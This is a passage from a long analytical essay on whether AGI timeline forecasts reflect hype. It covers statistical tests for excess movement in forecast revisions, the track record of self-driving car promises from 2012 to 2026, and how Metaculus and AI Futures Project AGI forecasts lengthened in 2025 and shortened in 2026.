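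Every forecaster can overshoot even if the average never does. Suppose news arrives that justifies moving forecasts 12 years earlier, and each year half of the people who have not yet looked at it do so. Each moves her date 18 years earlier, then reverses six of those years the year after. In the first year, the average moves nine years earlier. In the second, the first group's reversal partly offsets the moves of those who have just seen the news, and the total shift reaches 10.5 years. It then approaches 12 without passing it. This process could produce the pattern that Bordalo and colleagues found in economic forecasts, where individuals overreacted and their consensus underreacted.

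### Three years in which hype looks like underreaction

If each person instead waits three years before moving their forecast back, the average forecast overshoots. The table compares this group with one that is only slow. In the slow group, the news justifies a shift of 18 years, and people who look at it shift their forecasts by that much and keep them there.

| Year | Slow group, news worth 18 years | Excited group, news worth 12 years |
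|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years earlier than at the start | 9 years earlier than at the start |
| 2 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 17.4 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 17.7 | 12.5 |
| Eventually | 18 | 12 |

For three years the average forecast is identical in the two cases, and so are the individual forecasts, so no statistical test of them could tell the cases apart, however often researchers measured them. The cases differ only in whether the news justified moving the forecast by 12 years or 18, and researchers who already knew that could tell them apart without a test.

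Until a reversal comes, forecasts of nearer milestones offer only indirect evidence of hype. Hype should make those forecasts too optimistic as well, but people can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still misjudge what the scores imply for AGI.

### When a reversal is evidence of hype

Rational forecasts also reverse. The forecaster who had seen four fast years moved her date from 2038 to 2044 after a single slow one, because the slow year was evidence for a later date. A forecast can also move later because time has passed without AGI.

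Another problem is that people usually look for a reversal after they have seen a peak. The peak is the forecast with the earliest AGI date, so anyone who measures from it will find that forecasts then moved to later dates, whatever caused the movements.

A reversal shows hype only if it is larger than the bad news justifies and researchers have a rule for predicting it in advance. Bordalo and colleagues, for example, used the credit spread at the time of each forecast to predict later revisions to that forecast. A rule for technology forecasts might be to take every year in which a median date moved more than five years earlier and measure the revision over the next two years. Researchers would have to apply the rule to many technologies, because a single reversal, such as the move to later AGI dates in 2025, could have any of these causes.

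Waiting for more data on AGI alone would take too long. If neighbouring revisions have a true correlation of −0.3, as in the example with h at 0.5, researchers would need about 85 revisions, or 21 years of quarterly forecasts, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Testing for excess movement

The excess movement test avoids having to decide what the news was worth. It uses the rule that a rational forecaster's squared revisions should on average equal the fall in her uncertainty, p(1 − p). For a single revision from p to q, the difference between the two simplifies to:

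(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

If she is rational, her expected q equals p, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a forecast below 50% rises or one above 50% falls. The test therefore measures whether forecasts tend to move towards 50%, where uncertainty is greatest.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI before 2040 goes from 20% to 30%, 45%, 55% and then 65%.

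| Revision | Squared movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 0.0100 | −0.0500 | 0.06 |
| 30% to 45% | 0.0225 | −0.0375 | 0.06 |
| 45% to 55% | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 55% to 65% | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | −0.01 |
| Total | 0.0525 | −0.0675 | 0.12 |

She has changed her mind four times and is less certain than when she started. Her uncertainty should have fallen by 0.0525 on average, but it rose by 0.0675, so her excess movement is 0.12.

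That doesn't show that she overreacted. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% can have up to a 31% chance of reaching 65% at some point (0.20 / 0.65), and if she does, her excess movement will often be positive. A slow forecaster catching up with strong evidence could also make the same four revisions.

Her total excess movement also depends on how the path ends. If AGI arrives before 2040 and her forecast jumps from 65% to 100%, the total is 0.015. If her forecast instead rises to 100% through 75%, 85% and 95%, the total is −0.075, which is less movement than expected. If 2040 passes without AGI and her forecast drops from 65% to zero in one step, the total is 0.315.

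Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the ordinary version of their test only when the squared movements in a dataset add up to at least 3. A path like this one contributes 0.0525, so reaching 3 would take 58 of them. The paths should also come from different questions, because the same news moves everyone forecasting AGI.

In simulations with 100 separate paths, the test detected moderate overreaction 62% of the time, while a test of the correlation between neighbouring revisions detected it 14% of the time. With ten paths, the first test's detection rate fell to 10%. Augenblick and Rabin expect the correlation test to do better when people correct an overreaction in the next period, as in the formula with h.

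Their results for real forecasts suggest that excess movement is partly a personal habit. The geopolitical forecasters moved 20% too much overall, and among the more active ones, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Careless reporting is an unlikely explanation, because random errors in the reported probabilities would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, when the true belief was 50%, to produce the whole excess. If the habit carries over to AGI forecasts, researchers could measure it on questions that settle quickly and give less weight to the AGI revisions of people who usually move too much.

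Betting markets did much better. Across more than 286,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, the odds moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% too much once Augenblick and Rabin excluded the smallest trades. This may be because people can make money by betting against an exaggerated price. By contrast, when a computer program estimated baseball teams' chances during games, its estimates moved 7% too little. Since a program has no psychology, failing the test is not by itself evidence of a psychological bias.

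Average movement can also look about right when prices move too much at some times and too little at others. In the betting and option markets that Augenblick and colleagues studied, prices moved too much long before the outcome and too little close to it, so a market in AGI dates might still move too much while the outcome is far off.

### How often technologies follow the hype cycle

People who expect enthusiasm for AI to collapse often cite the hype cycle, a chart that the consultancy Gartner publishes for many fields of technology. It shows expectations for a new technology rising to a peak, falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovering gradually as the technology becomes useful. Gartner presents the chart as a guide to how a technology will develop.

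The technology writer David Gerard objects that the cycle does not come from empirical studies and does not account for technologies that fail to follow it. He adds that it appeals to people promoting failed technologies, because it implies that success will come after the trough.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the investor Michael Mullany checked Gartner's hype cycle against the charts Gartner had published since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful moved from launch to widespread use in roughly the way the cycle predicts. More than 50 appeared on the charts for only one year, and several technologies that became important hardly appeared on them.

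The Economist extended his work in a 2024 column, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full sequence of excitement, disappointment and widespread adoption. Many others spread without a slump. Of those that did slump, about six in ten never recovered. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also searched Gartner's own records for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in them.

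Even these figures may overstate how common slumps are, because of how Gartner chooses technologies for its chart. It reviews more than 2,000 and selects the ones it considers relevant, according to Analytics India Magazine (2016). If it tends to pick the most discussed technologies, many will be near a temporary high. Suppose half of the variation in attention between technologies is lasting and half is luck that changes every year. The few dozen most discussed will then lose half of their lead over the rest by the following year, on average. A chart of them would show a peak and a slump even if nobody had expected too much.

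The measurements are also weak. Gartner decides where to place each technology on a curve it has already drawn, so the chart can't show a technology that rises without falling. Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Economist that such "vibe-based data" can't support definite conclusions. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked* describes a study that instead used figures for investment, public interest, adoption and media coverage. The study suggested that any trough for generative AI may be shorter or shallower than many people expected.

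Better measures of attention would still not show whether forecasters had overshot. Newspapers may lose interest in AI while forecasters keep the same AGI date, and forecasters may move their date later while investment keeps growing. The hype cycle gives no size or timing for the fall in expectations, so people can call any slump the trough and any later rise the recovery. A real test needs forecasts with dates attached, made before anyone knew the outcome, so the driverless car forecasts of the 2010s are more useful than Gartner's charts.

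## Self-driving car forecasts from 2012 to 2022 and what followed

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Other executives made bolder promises over the next few years, and by 2022 several of their companies had left the business. Most of the promised dates have now passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

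Most of the famous forecasts came from people selling the technology. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, an exception, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explains that he was reacting to immense hype, including fears that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
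|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla had not achieved it by the end of 2025 |
| August 2016 | Ford | Taxis without steering wheels or pedals in 2021 | Ford gave up on Argo AI, the company developing the system, in October 2022 |
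| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars by 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors, owner of Cruise | Driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022; General Motors disbanded it in December 2024 |
| January 2018 | Brooks | Taxis with fixed stops no earlier than 2021; taxis that stop anywhere no earlier than 2032 | Waymo had a San Francisco service resembling the second kind by 2024 |
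| April 2019 | Elon Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started with about 30 cars in Austin in 2025, each with an employee on board |
| January 2022 | Elon Musk | Teslas drive themselves more safely than people that year | Tesla had no driverless service that year |
| October 2025 | Elon Musk | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | He cut the target to about 60 in November |

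How early these forecasts were depends on what counts as driverless. Brin's date was three years too early if Waymo's suburban service near Phoenix counts, and about seven years too early if only a service across a large city does. Brooks (2026) argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that neither is what people meant by a self-driving car in 2018, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. Cruise admitted that people intervened a few per cent of the time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

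Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions by executives, which he collected in 2017. Eighteen had come due by January 2026, and by his count none had come true. Some might count as having come true under a looser definition, but they would still have been late.

Forecasts of how widely people would use driverless cars were less accurate than forecasts of when the first service would start. Zimmer expected driverless cars to provide most of Lyft's rides by 2021. Goldman Sachs estimated that robotaxis had less than 1% of the US ride-hailing market when more than 1,500 of them were operating in five American cities. Waymo's fleet alone reached that size in May 2025.

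### Dates that came nearer and then moved away

The company forecasts are less regular than the smooth approach and subsequent retreat that people often describe. The promised years, in the order companies announced them, were 2017, 2017, 2021, 2021 and 2019. Different people were promising different things, so the differences between these years are not revisions. However, the time from announcement to promised date did shrink, from five years in Brin's forecast to two in General Motors' plan for Cruise, and more companies began making forecasts.

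Some of the optimism had a sound basis. Neural networks with many layers had beaten older computer vision methods in 2012, and self-driving cars depend on vision. In late 2017 Waymo began testing cars on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. Some outsiders were enthusiastic too. In early 2018 the transport consultancy Fehr & Peers ran a Delphi panel of outside experts and its own staff for *What do Leading Transportation Experts Say About AV Travel in 2050?* The panel expected autonomous vehicles to make up a larger share of cars in 2050 than other studies' average prediction of roughly 60%.

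An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Cruise postponed its launch the following year. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units. When Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI in October 2022, Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. A year later, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another car had just hit, and Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. General Motors suspended the service and never brought it back.

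Part of the reversal was unavoidable, since a forecast of 2021 has to move later once 2021 has passed. The rest could be a correction of an earlier overshoot or a response to bad news. Telling these apart requires knowing what forecast the evidence available in 2017 justified, and the best guide is how people without a product to sell interpreted that evidence.

Brooks thought in January 2018 that even a taxi limited to fixed stops, good weather and certain hours was at least three years away. AI researchers were also cautious. Zhang and colleagues report that the median forecast among 23 respondents gave a self-driving milestone a 1% chance within one year and a 20% chance within five. The mean for five years was higher, at 29%, and at least one respondent was certain. In forecasting a first service in 2019 or 2021, companies mostly came no closer to the truth than outsiders did. They should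 have come closer if their private test results, which they might have cited to defend their earlier dates, had been a good reason for confidence.

So the companies' dates look too early even by the standards of the time. The later bad news is harder to interpret. Nobody in 2017 could have known about Cruise's accident, and a forecaster who expected Cruise to lead the industry was right to move her date later. But the closures were weaker evidence about the technology than they seemed, because a company can also close when it runs out of money or its owners lose patience, and Waymo was still operating.

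Suppose someone believed in 2017 that city-wide driverless taxis would arrive in 2019, and later adopted Brooks's earliest date of 2032, a shift of 13 years. If Waymo's service in 2024 is the right comparison, the first forecast was five years too early and the revised one was eight years too late. The example is harsh on Brooks, who would not accept that comparison, and it uses an outcome that nobody knew at the time. Still, it shows why the size of a reversal is a poor measure of the original error.

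### When the forecast is always "next year"

Musk's forecasts followed a different pattern. In December 2015 he put the date at about the end of 2017, and in January 2022 he put it at the end of 2022. The date moved five years later in a little over six years, while the wait he forecast stayed at two years or less. In a hype episode, the date first comes much nearer and then recedes, whereas Musk's date was near from the start and kept receding.

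The usual tests can give misleading results for this pattern. If someone says "next year" every January, every revision is a delay of exactly one year. Nordhaus's regression of revisions on earlier revisions then has a slope of 1 when run without a constant, which looks like extreme underreaction to bad news. With a constant, the slope can't be estimated because the revisions never vary.

A rational forecaster can also keep predicting the same wait for a while. If she thinks success has a 50% chance each year, however long she has already waited, her median date is always a year away. But if the 50% is right, the chance of seven failures in a row is only one in 128, and she should have begun to doubt her estimate long before the seventh.

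Suppose she starts out thinking that the yearly chance of success is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, which gives her a 30% chance of success in the first year. Seven failures in a row are about 61 times as likely at 10% as at 50%, so after them she is 98% sure of the lower figure. Her chance of success in the eighth year has fallen to about 11%, and her expected wait has grown. If she still forecasts the same wait after repeated failures, she is either not learning from them or not publishing what she believes.

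### Why companies promise early dates

Tesla had a direct reason to name early dates. According to Brooks, many buyers paid for its self-driving software because the company had told them their cars could soon work as taxis. Other companies needed investors to fund the years of development before a driverless taxi earns much, and investors are less likely to fund a product that is 15 years away.

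A simple way to include this incentive is to write a company's published date as:

F(t) = B(t) − a

Here B(t) is the date the company privately expects, and a is the number of years it subtracts from that date in public. Suppose it expects 2025 and says 2021, so that a is 4. If good news brings its private date forward to 2023, it says 2019. Both dates move by two years, so the published revisions look just like honest ones. As long as a stays the same, no test of the correlation between revisions can detect the subtraction. It shows up only in the forecast errors, because the published dates are four years too early on average.

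The incentive can also change suddenly. If the company abandons the project and no longer needs investors for it, a falls to zero and the company's forecast date moves back by four years without any news. The incentive may even become negative, because an executive who has just closed a division has a reason to say that the whole industry is far from success. When Ford closed Argo AI, its chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. He may have been right, but his statement was no more independent of Ford's interests than the company's promise in 2016.

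Not all company forecasts are too early. Waymo said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It already had a working service and was forecasting its own next steps over a few months, which is much easier than forecasting when something will be invented.

### The truck-driving question in the AI Impacts surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, who were not promoting a taxi service, expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027. Grace and colleagues report that by 2022 the expected date was later.

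Researchers' increased caution was not specific to driving, so the surveys don't support blaming it on the troubles of self-driving cars. Researchers also gave later dates than in 2016 for when AI could do the work of surgeons and retail salespeople, and for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks in that survey.

Truck driving stood out between 2022 and 2023 because its forecast automation date hardly moved while others became earlier. Among people who named a year for each probability, the date for retail sales moved about three and a half years earlier, and the date for surgery about six. The date for truck driving moved later by an estimated less than two months. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 years later to 2.4 years earlier, so a modest change in either direction remains possible.

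The other items suggest that researchers were responding to news about language models. Their date for AI that can write a bestseller moved six years earlier, but their dates for folding laundry and assembling LEGO showed no clear change. The date for a race on foot against the fastest human runners doesn't fit this pattern, since it moved three and a half years earlier. Overall, this looks more like a response to particular evidence than general excitement, which should have made the truck date earlier too. It doesn't rule out overreaction to language models themselves.

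Goldman Sachs cut its forecast for fully autonomous cars in 2030 from about 3.5% of worldwide sales to 2.5%, but raised its 2027 forecast for cars that still need a driver's supervision from about 24% of sales to 30%. A general loss of faith in the technology would have lowered both forecasts.

### Whether the pessimism went too far

In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets of San Francisco. The order applied to Cruise. The article also quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner. No such collapse followed, either in AI generally or in driverless taxis.

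Waymo operated in three metropolitan areas at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025. Its total reached ten when it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *Autonomous vehicles*. At that point, Waymo was aiming for more than 20 cities and a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026.

Brooks judges that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like what he had expected no earlier than 2032, and that it arrived eight years ahead of that date. He withholds full credit because the service relies on remote staff. There is a good argument for this, since removing the driver was meant to remove the cost of employing one, and on-call staff add some of that cost back. But passengers in 2018 would probably have called a taxi with no driver inside driverless.

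Brooks's record is also hard to judge because he predicts the earliest date by which something could happen. "No earlier than 2032" is wrong if the event happens in 2024, but a late arrival can never make it wrong. Someone who made such predictions about many unlikely inventions would have an excellent score if none of them ever appeared. Brooks doesn't always take advantage of this. He said that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and he now calls himself way too optimistic, although the prediction will almost certainly hold.

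He may still be right about scale. In 2018 he said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In January 2026, he expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of the year, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo reached ten by February. Even if it reached 20 by December, it would have to grow to two and a half times that number in 2027, which is a lot for one year.

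Industry experts kept moving their dates later while Waymo grew. McKinsey's *Where to next?* found that they had pushed back their dates for most uses of self-driving technology by one to two years since its 2023 survey, and now expected large-scale robotaxi services around the world in 2030. At least a year had passed between the surveys, so much of the delay matched the time elapsed. The experts still expected to wait about as long as before, even though passengers could already hail a robotaxi in several cities.

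Other forecasts from this period confidently predict growth but give cautious figures. Goldman Sachs forecasts about 35,000 robotaxis in the United States in 2030, with roughly 8% of the ride-hailing market. The fleet would have to nearly double every year from 1,500 in 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, mostly in China and the United States.

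The pessimists of 2022 and 2023 were too pessimistic about whether the cars would work in a big city, but more accurate about how long they would take to matter commercially. Waymo had about 1,800 cars in August 2025, according to an estimate Brooks cites, and only 36 of them were in Atlanta.

### What carries over to AGI forecasts

Companies' record of promises about self-driving cars is a good reason to discount AGI dates from people who are raising money for AI. It is a much weaker reason to discount the whole AGI series, because Metaculus users and surveyed researchers also moved their dates earlier, and few of them had anything to sell. Forecasters without a self-driving product to sell disagreed with each other, and the more cautious of them predicted the arrival of the first services more accurately than the companies did.

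A driverless taxi service also needs permits, vehicles, depots and a business that can survive a serious accident, and some definitions of AGI include no such requirements. The AI Impacts surveys exclude adoption, so a delay like the one in building taxi fleets would not change when their definition is met. The expert panel's definition is closer to the taxi case because it requires a product on sale at a limited cost.

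The need for reliability carries over better to AGI. A car that drives correctly 99% of the time is useless as a taxi, and the last 1% took the industry years. AI agents have a similar gap between what they can do sometimes and what they can do dependably, which is why GPT-5's 80% time horizon was so much shorter than its 50% one. A forecaster who extrapolates from the best demonstrations could make the same mistake carmakers made in 2016. How much this gap delays AGI depends on whether the definition of AGI requires dependable work.

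Forecasters should also expect disagreement about what counts as AGI. An AI system that does an accountant's job but asks a person for help twice a day is much like a Waymo that asks for help at a dark traffic light. Some people would call the system AGI and others wouldn't, and the dates they forecast could differ by years for that reason alone.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that people choose self-driving cars because those forecasts are well known to have failed. Suppose forecasts for ten technologies moved earlier just as fast, and three later reversed. Someone looking for a warning would pick one of those three, and would have told the same story if nine had reversed. The case can therefore show that an overshoot is possible in a field close to AGI, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely one is. Someone with the opposite view could pick forecasts of AI's mathematical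 ability, which were far too slow, and learn just as little about the odds.

The conclusion also depends on the end date. Someone judging the technology in October 2022, when Argo AI closed, would have concluded that it was mostly hype. By February 2026, when Waymo was in ten metropolitan areas, the same person would have concluded that optimists had predicted the cars a few years too early and the market for them much too early.

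## The lengthening of AGI forecasts in 2025 and the shortening in 2026

The end date of the series matters just as much in judging AGI forecasts. They mostly moved later in 2025, so in January 2026 anyone who thought the earlier dates had been hype could cite that shift as evidence. By December 2026, most of the best-known forecasts were earlier than they had been before the shift began.

### Metaculus from January 2025 to December 2026

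| Reading | General AI with robotics | Years away | Weakly general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 | December 2026 | 1.9 |
| July 2025 | – | – | May 2027 | 1.8 |
| October 2025 | – | – | October 2027 | 2.0 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 | – | – |
| Late February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | August 2032 | about 6.4 | – | – |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 | June 2028 | 2.0 |
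| Summer or autumn 2026 | November 2030 | about 4 | September 2027 | about 1 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 | – | – |

For the harder question, the figures for January 2025 and January 2026 come from 80,000 Hours. Those for late February and spring 2026 come from copies of the question page stored by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The rest come directly from Metaculus.

Forecast dates move later when time passes without decisive news, and that alone can account for the shift in the weakly general question. Its median moved 18 months later in the 17 months to June 2026, so the expected wait stayed at about two years. Forecasters who keep predicting a two-year wait should eventually doubt their estimate, but these forecasters had little reason to yet. If the median wait is two years and the chance of arrival is constant over time, there is a 61% chance that the event will not occur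 within 17 months.

The median date for the harder question moved 28 months later over about 12 months, so the passage of time explains less than half of the change. According to 80,000 Hours, the date by which forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance also moved later, by two years, between February 2025 and February 2026.

Forecasts shortened unevenly in 2026. The median for the harder question moved 15 months earlier by spring, six months later by June, and then more than two years earlier. Most of that last move probably happened before METR's November report on Anthropic, which many commentators treat as the turning point. The page that showed a median of November 2030 for the harder question also showed a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI falling before 23 September 2026. Forecasters would be unlikely to leave that much probability on dates that had already passed, so these figures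 probably date from September or earlier.

### Forecasters who revised their own dates

A change in the Metaculus median could come from new members joining rather than existing members revising their forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* avoids this problem by following 15 forecasters over time, most of them individuals. FutureSearch, which sells AI tools for research and forecasting, chose people who had published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty. It also included Metaculus and itself.

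During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei moved their AGI forecasts later. Only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four dates, so a revision from January 2026 can appear under late 2025, and it admits that some forecasters' definitions of AGI only loosely match its own. Several forecasters also read and defer to one another. A count of people who revised also leaves out anyone who saw the same news and kept their forecast.

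The tracker's author also writes that he feels he knows which way he will update next. If so, the martingale property implies that he should already have updated, which he partly acknowledges.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters give the most detailed record of individual revisions, although the milestone changed along the way.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What they were forecasting |
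|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | For Kokotajlo, rapid self-improvement by AI; for Lifland, AI that outperforms human programmers |
| Around the end of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | AI that can replace a company's programmers |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | The same |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | The same, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers, with the same condition |

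Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland's median went from 2030 to 2032 and back to 2030 in a little over a year. The November revision was larger than it appears in the table, because the project expects AI to replace researchers only after it can replace programmers.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025 and 2026, and their average rating of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose. About 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point, a difference of only about ten people. If ratings fell in late 2025 and recovered by spring 2026, two surveys would not have shown it.

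### How much of the earlier fall the lengthening undid

The lengthening in 2025 was small compared with the shortening before it. In 2020 the median forecast for the harder question was roughly 2070, and it later came forward by about 38 years, to July 2031. It then moved back 28 months, which reversed 6% of the earlier change.

The forecast wait for AGI fell from 50 years to 6.5, a factor of almost eight, and then rose to 7.8, a factor of 1.2. The rise reversed 3% of the fall measured in years, or about 9% measured on a logarithmic scale.

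Someone who thinks the hype began with ChatGPT would measure the fall from October 2022, when the median was 2040. The lengthening undid about a quarter of that fall. This is too small to suggest that the whole fall since 2020 was an overshoot, but it could have corrected a good part of an overshoot that began in late 2022. The median then moved 43 months earlier between January and December 2026, about one and a half times the size of the lengthening.

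Both turns look modest when expressed as probabilities. In January 2025 Metaculus gave AGI before July 2031 a 50% chance. Interpolating between Metaculus's June 2026 quartiles gives about 40%, and the same method gives about 53% for the summer or autumn reading. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has up to an 83% chance of falling to 40% at some point, and from there up to a 75% chance of later reaching 53%.

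The two changes count as excess movement, because the squared revisions add up to about 0.027 while uncertainty hardly changed. But by Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb, a proper test would need more than a hundred series like this one.

### Excitement over reasoning models

The case for hype starts with the reaction to o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, in late 2024. 80,000 Hours recounts that in January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company knew how to build AGI, and Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. Later in the year the mood reversed, and forecasts became longer than they had been before the reasoning models appeared.

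The Metaculus forecast moved only slightly towards earlier dates before its retreat, whereas a large move would be expected if excitement had pushed it too far. The harder question's median was October 2031 in 2023 and July 2031 at the start of 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced o3. It was 2030 at one point in early 2025, so the excitement may have brought it forward by about a year. Measured from July 2031, the median then moved later by 16 months more than the passage of time can explain. An overshoot of about a year could explain much of that shift, but there are too few readings to establish that one happened.

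Hype fits the public mood better than the forecasts. 80,000 Hours thinks the talk in early 2025 went beyond what people believed. In February 2026, it also judged that sentiment had probably overshot towards calm by October 2025 and then towards urgency in early 2026. The Metaculus median for the harder question was still 2033 at the time of that judgement.

### What forecasters learned during 2025

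There were also specific reasons to expect AGI later. The most important was that reasoning models' skills in mathematics and programming mostly did not carry over to messier work, such as organising an event, though many people had hoped they would. Companies trained these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This works best in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that the failure to carry over made him expect AGI later, because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

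Cost was another reason. Much of the recent improvement had come from longer thinking time, and at the frontier some AI agents already cost as much per hour as a human software engineer.

Reinforcement learning also looked inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, for the same computing power, this training might be a millionth as efficient as training a model to predict text.

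These findings justified later dates even though AI was still improving, because they concerned how long the improvement could continue. But some were weaker than they seemed. Epoch AI later replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and his estimate of a millionth relied on limited data from early reasoning models. On one reasoning test, OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question in late 2024, and a year later it matched that performance for $11 a question. A forecaster who treated the high cost of the newest models as a lasting barrier was therefore overreacting to a real problem.

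The news of early 2026 was just as specific. On the same day in early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at long programming tasks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

This improvement was consistent with the finding about generalisation. 80,000 Hours attributes it to training on the tasks themselves, so the skills had still not spread on their own from mathematics. But that failure mattered less once companies had found a way around it, at least for programming.

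### Did AI progress slow down?

No major index of AI capability slowed when forecasts lengthened. Epoch's index kept rising at the faster rate it had shown since 2024, and GPT-5's score was close to that trend. METR's time horizon also grew faster. Greenblatt calculated in August 2025 that it had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run.

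He had nevertheless thought progress might be even faster, and he had seen no very large jumps. A forecaster can therefore rationally lengthen her forecast even when progress speeds up, if it speeds up less than she expected. This is easy to miss when comparing AGI dates with capability metrics, because the metrics don't show what forecasters expected.

The date also depends heavily on small differences in the assumed pace. Greenblatt extrapolated from 2025 to the point when AI could do month-long tasks 80% of the time. Reaching that point from GPT-5's 25 minutes requires between eight and nine doublings. That takes four years at 170 days per doubling, the figure he used, and a little over three at the 135 days he had measured for 2025.

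The AI Futures Project revised its estimates of the same quantity in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. Over eight or nine doublings, Kokotajlo's change alone shortens the forecast by about a year. Some of this revision came late, since the fast trend was already visible in 2025.

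Measured progress alone does not explain the forecasts well. A forecaster who was unsure whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, and who looked only at the index, should have moved her date earlier after another fast year, but the Metaculus median moved later. Its members may have been responding to the evidence about cost and generalisation or to a change of mood, and either would produce the same median.

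### Changes of model and definition

Some of the movement came more from forecasters improving their models than from new evidence about AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model that put full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In the new model, AI speeds up AI research less before it can do all the programming.

Such a revision looks like the reversal of hype because the date moves later without any bad news. The martingale property assumes that a forecaster has already worked out everything her information implies, but nobody has, so she may find a mistake in her reasoning at any time. If she can guess the direction her mistakes tend to take, though, she should allow for that in advance.

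In April 2025 the old model gave Lifland a date of December 2028, but he published 2030 because he suspected that the model had flaws. When the new model gave late 2030, he again published a later date than the model's, 2032. Despite this allowance, his published date moved about two years later, roughly as far as the models' dates did.

Newspapers made the shift look even larger. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the new date for autonomous programming, the early 2030s, with 2027, the year in the scenario. The scenario's authors already had later medians when they published it, as AI Futures Project explained to readers who asked about the apparent four-year delay.

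Changes in method also contributed to the shortening in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon he thought AI needed to replace programmers from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This removed about one and a half doublings from his forecast, or six months at the pace he now assumes. The change was a response to news, but it also made the target easier to reach.

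In August, Lifland and colleagues specified that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. Some of them had already been assuming this, though the project's documents had implied the opposite. The new condition alone would move the date earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown. The update also added two ways to estimate when AI could replace programmers, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

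Changes to the AI Futures Project's models explain much of why its forecasts lengthened. They cannot explain the whole pattern, because the Metaculus median moved in the same directions and Metaculus announced no comparable change to its questions.

### The report on Anthropic
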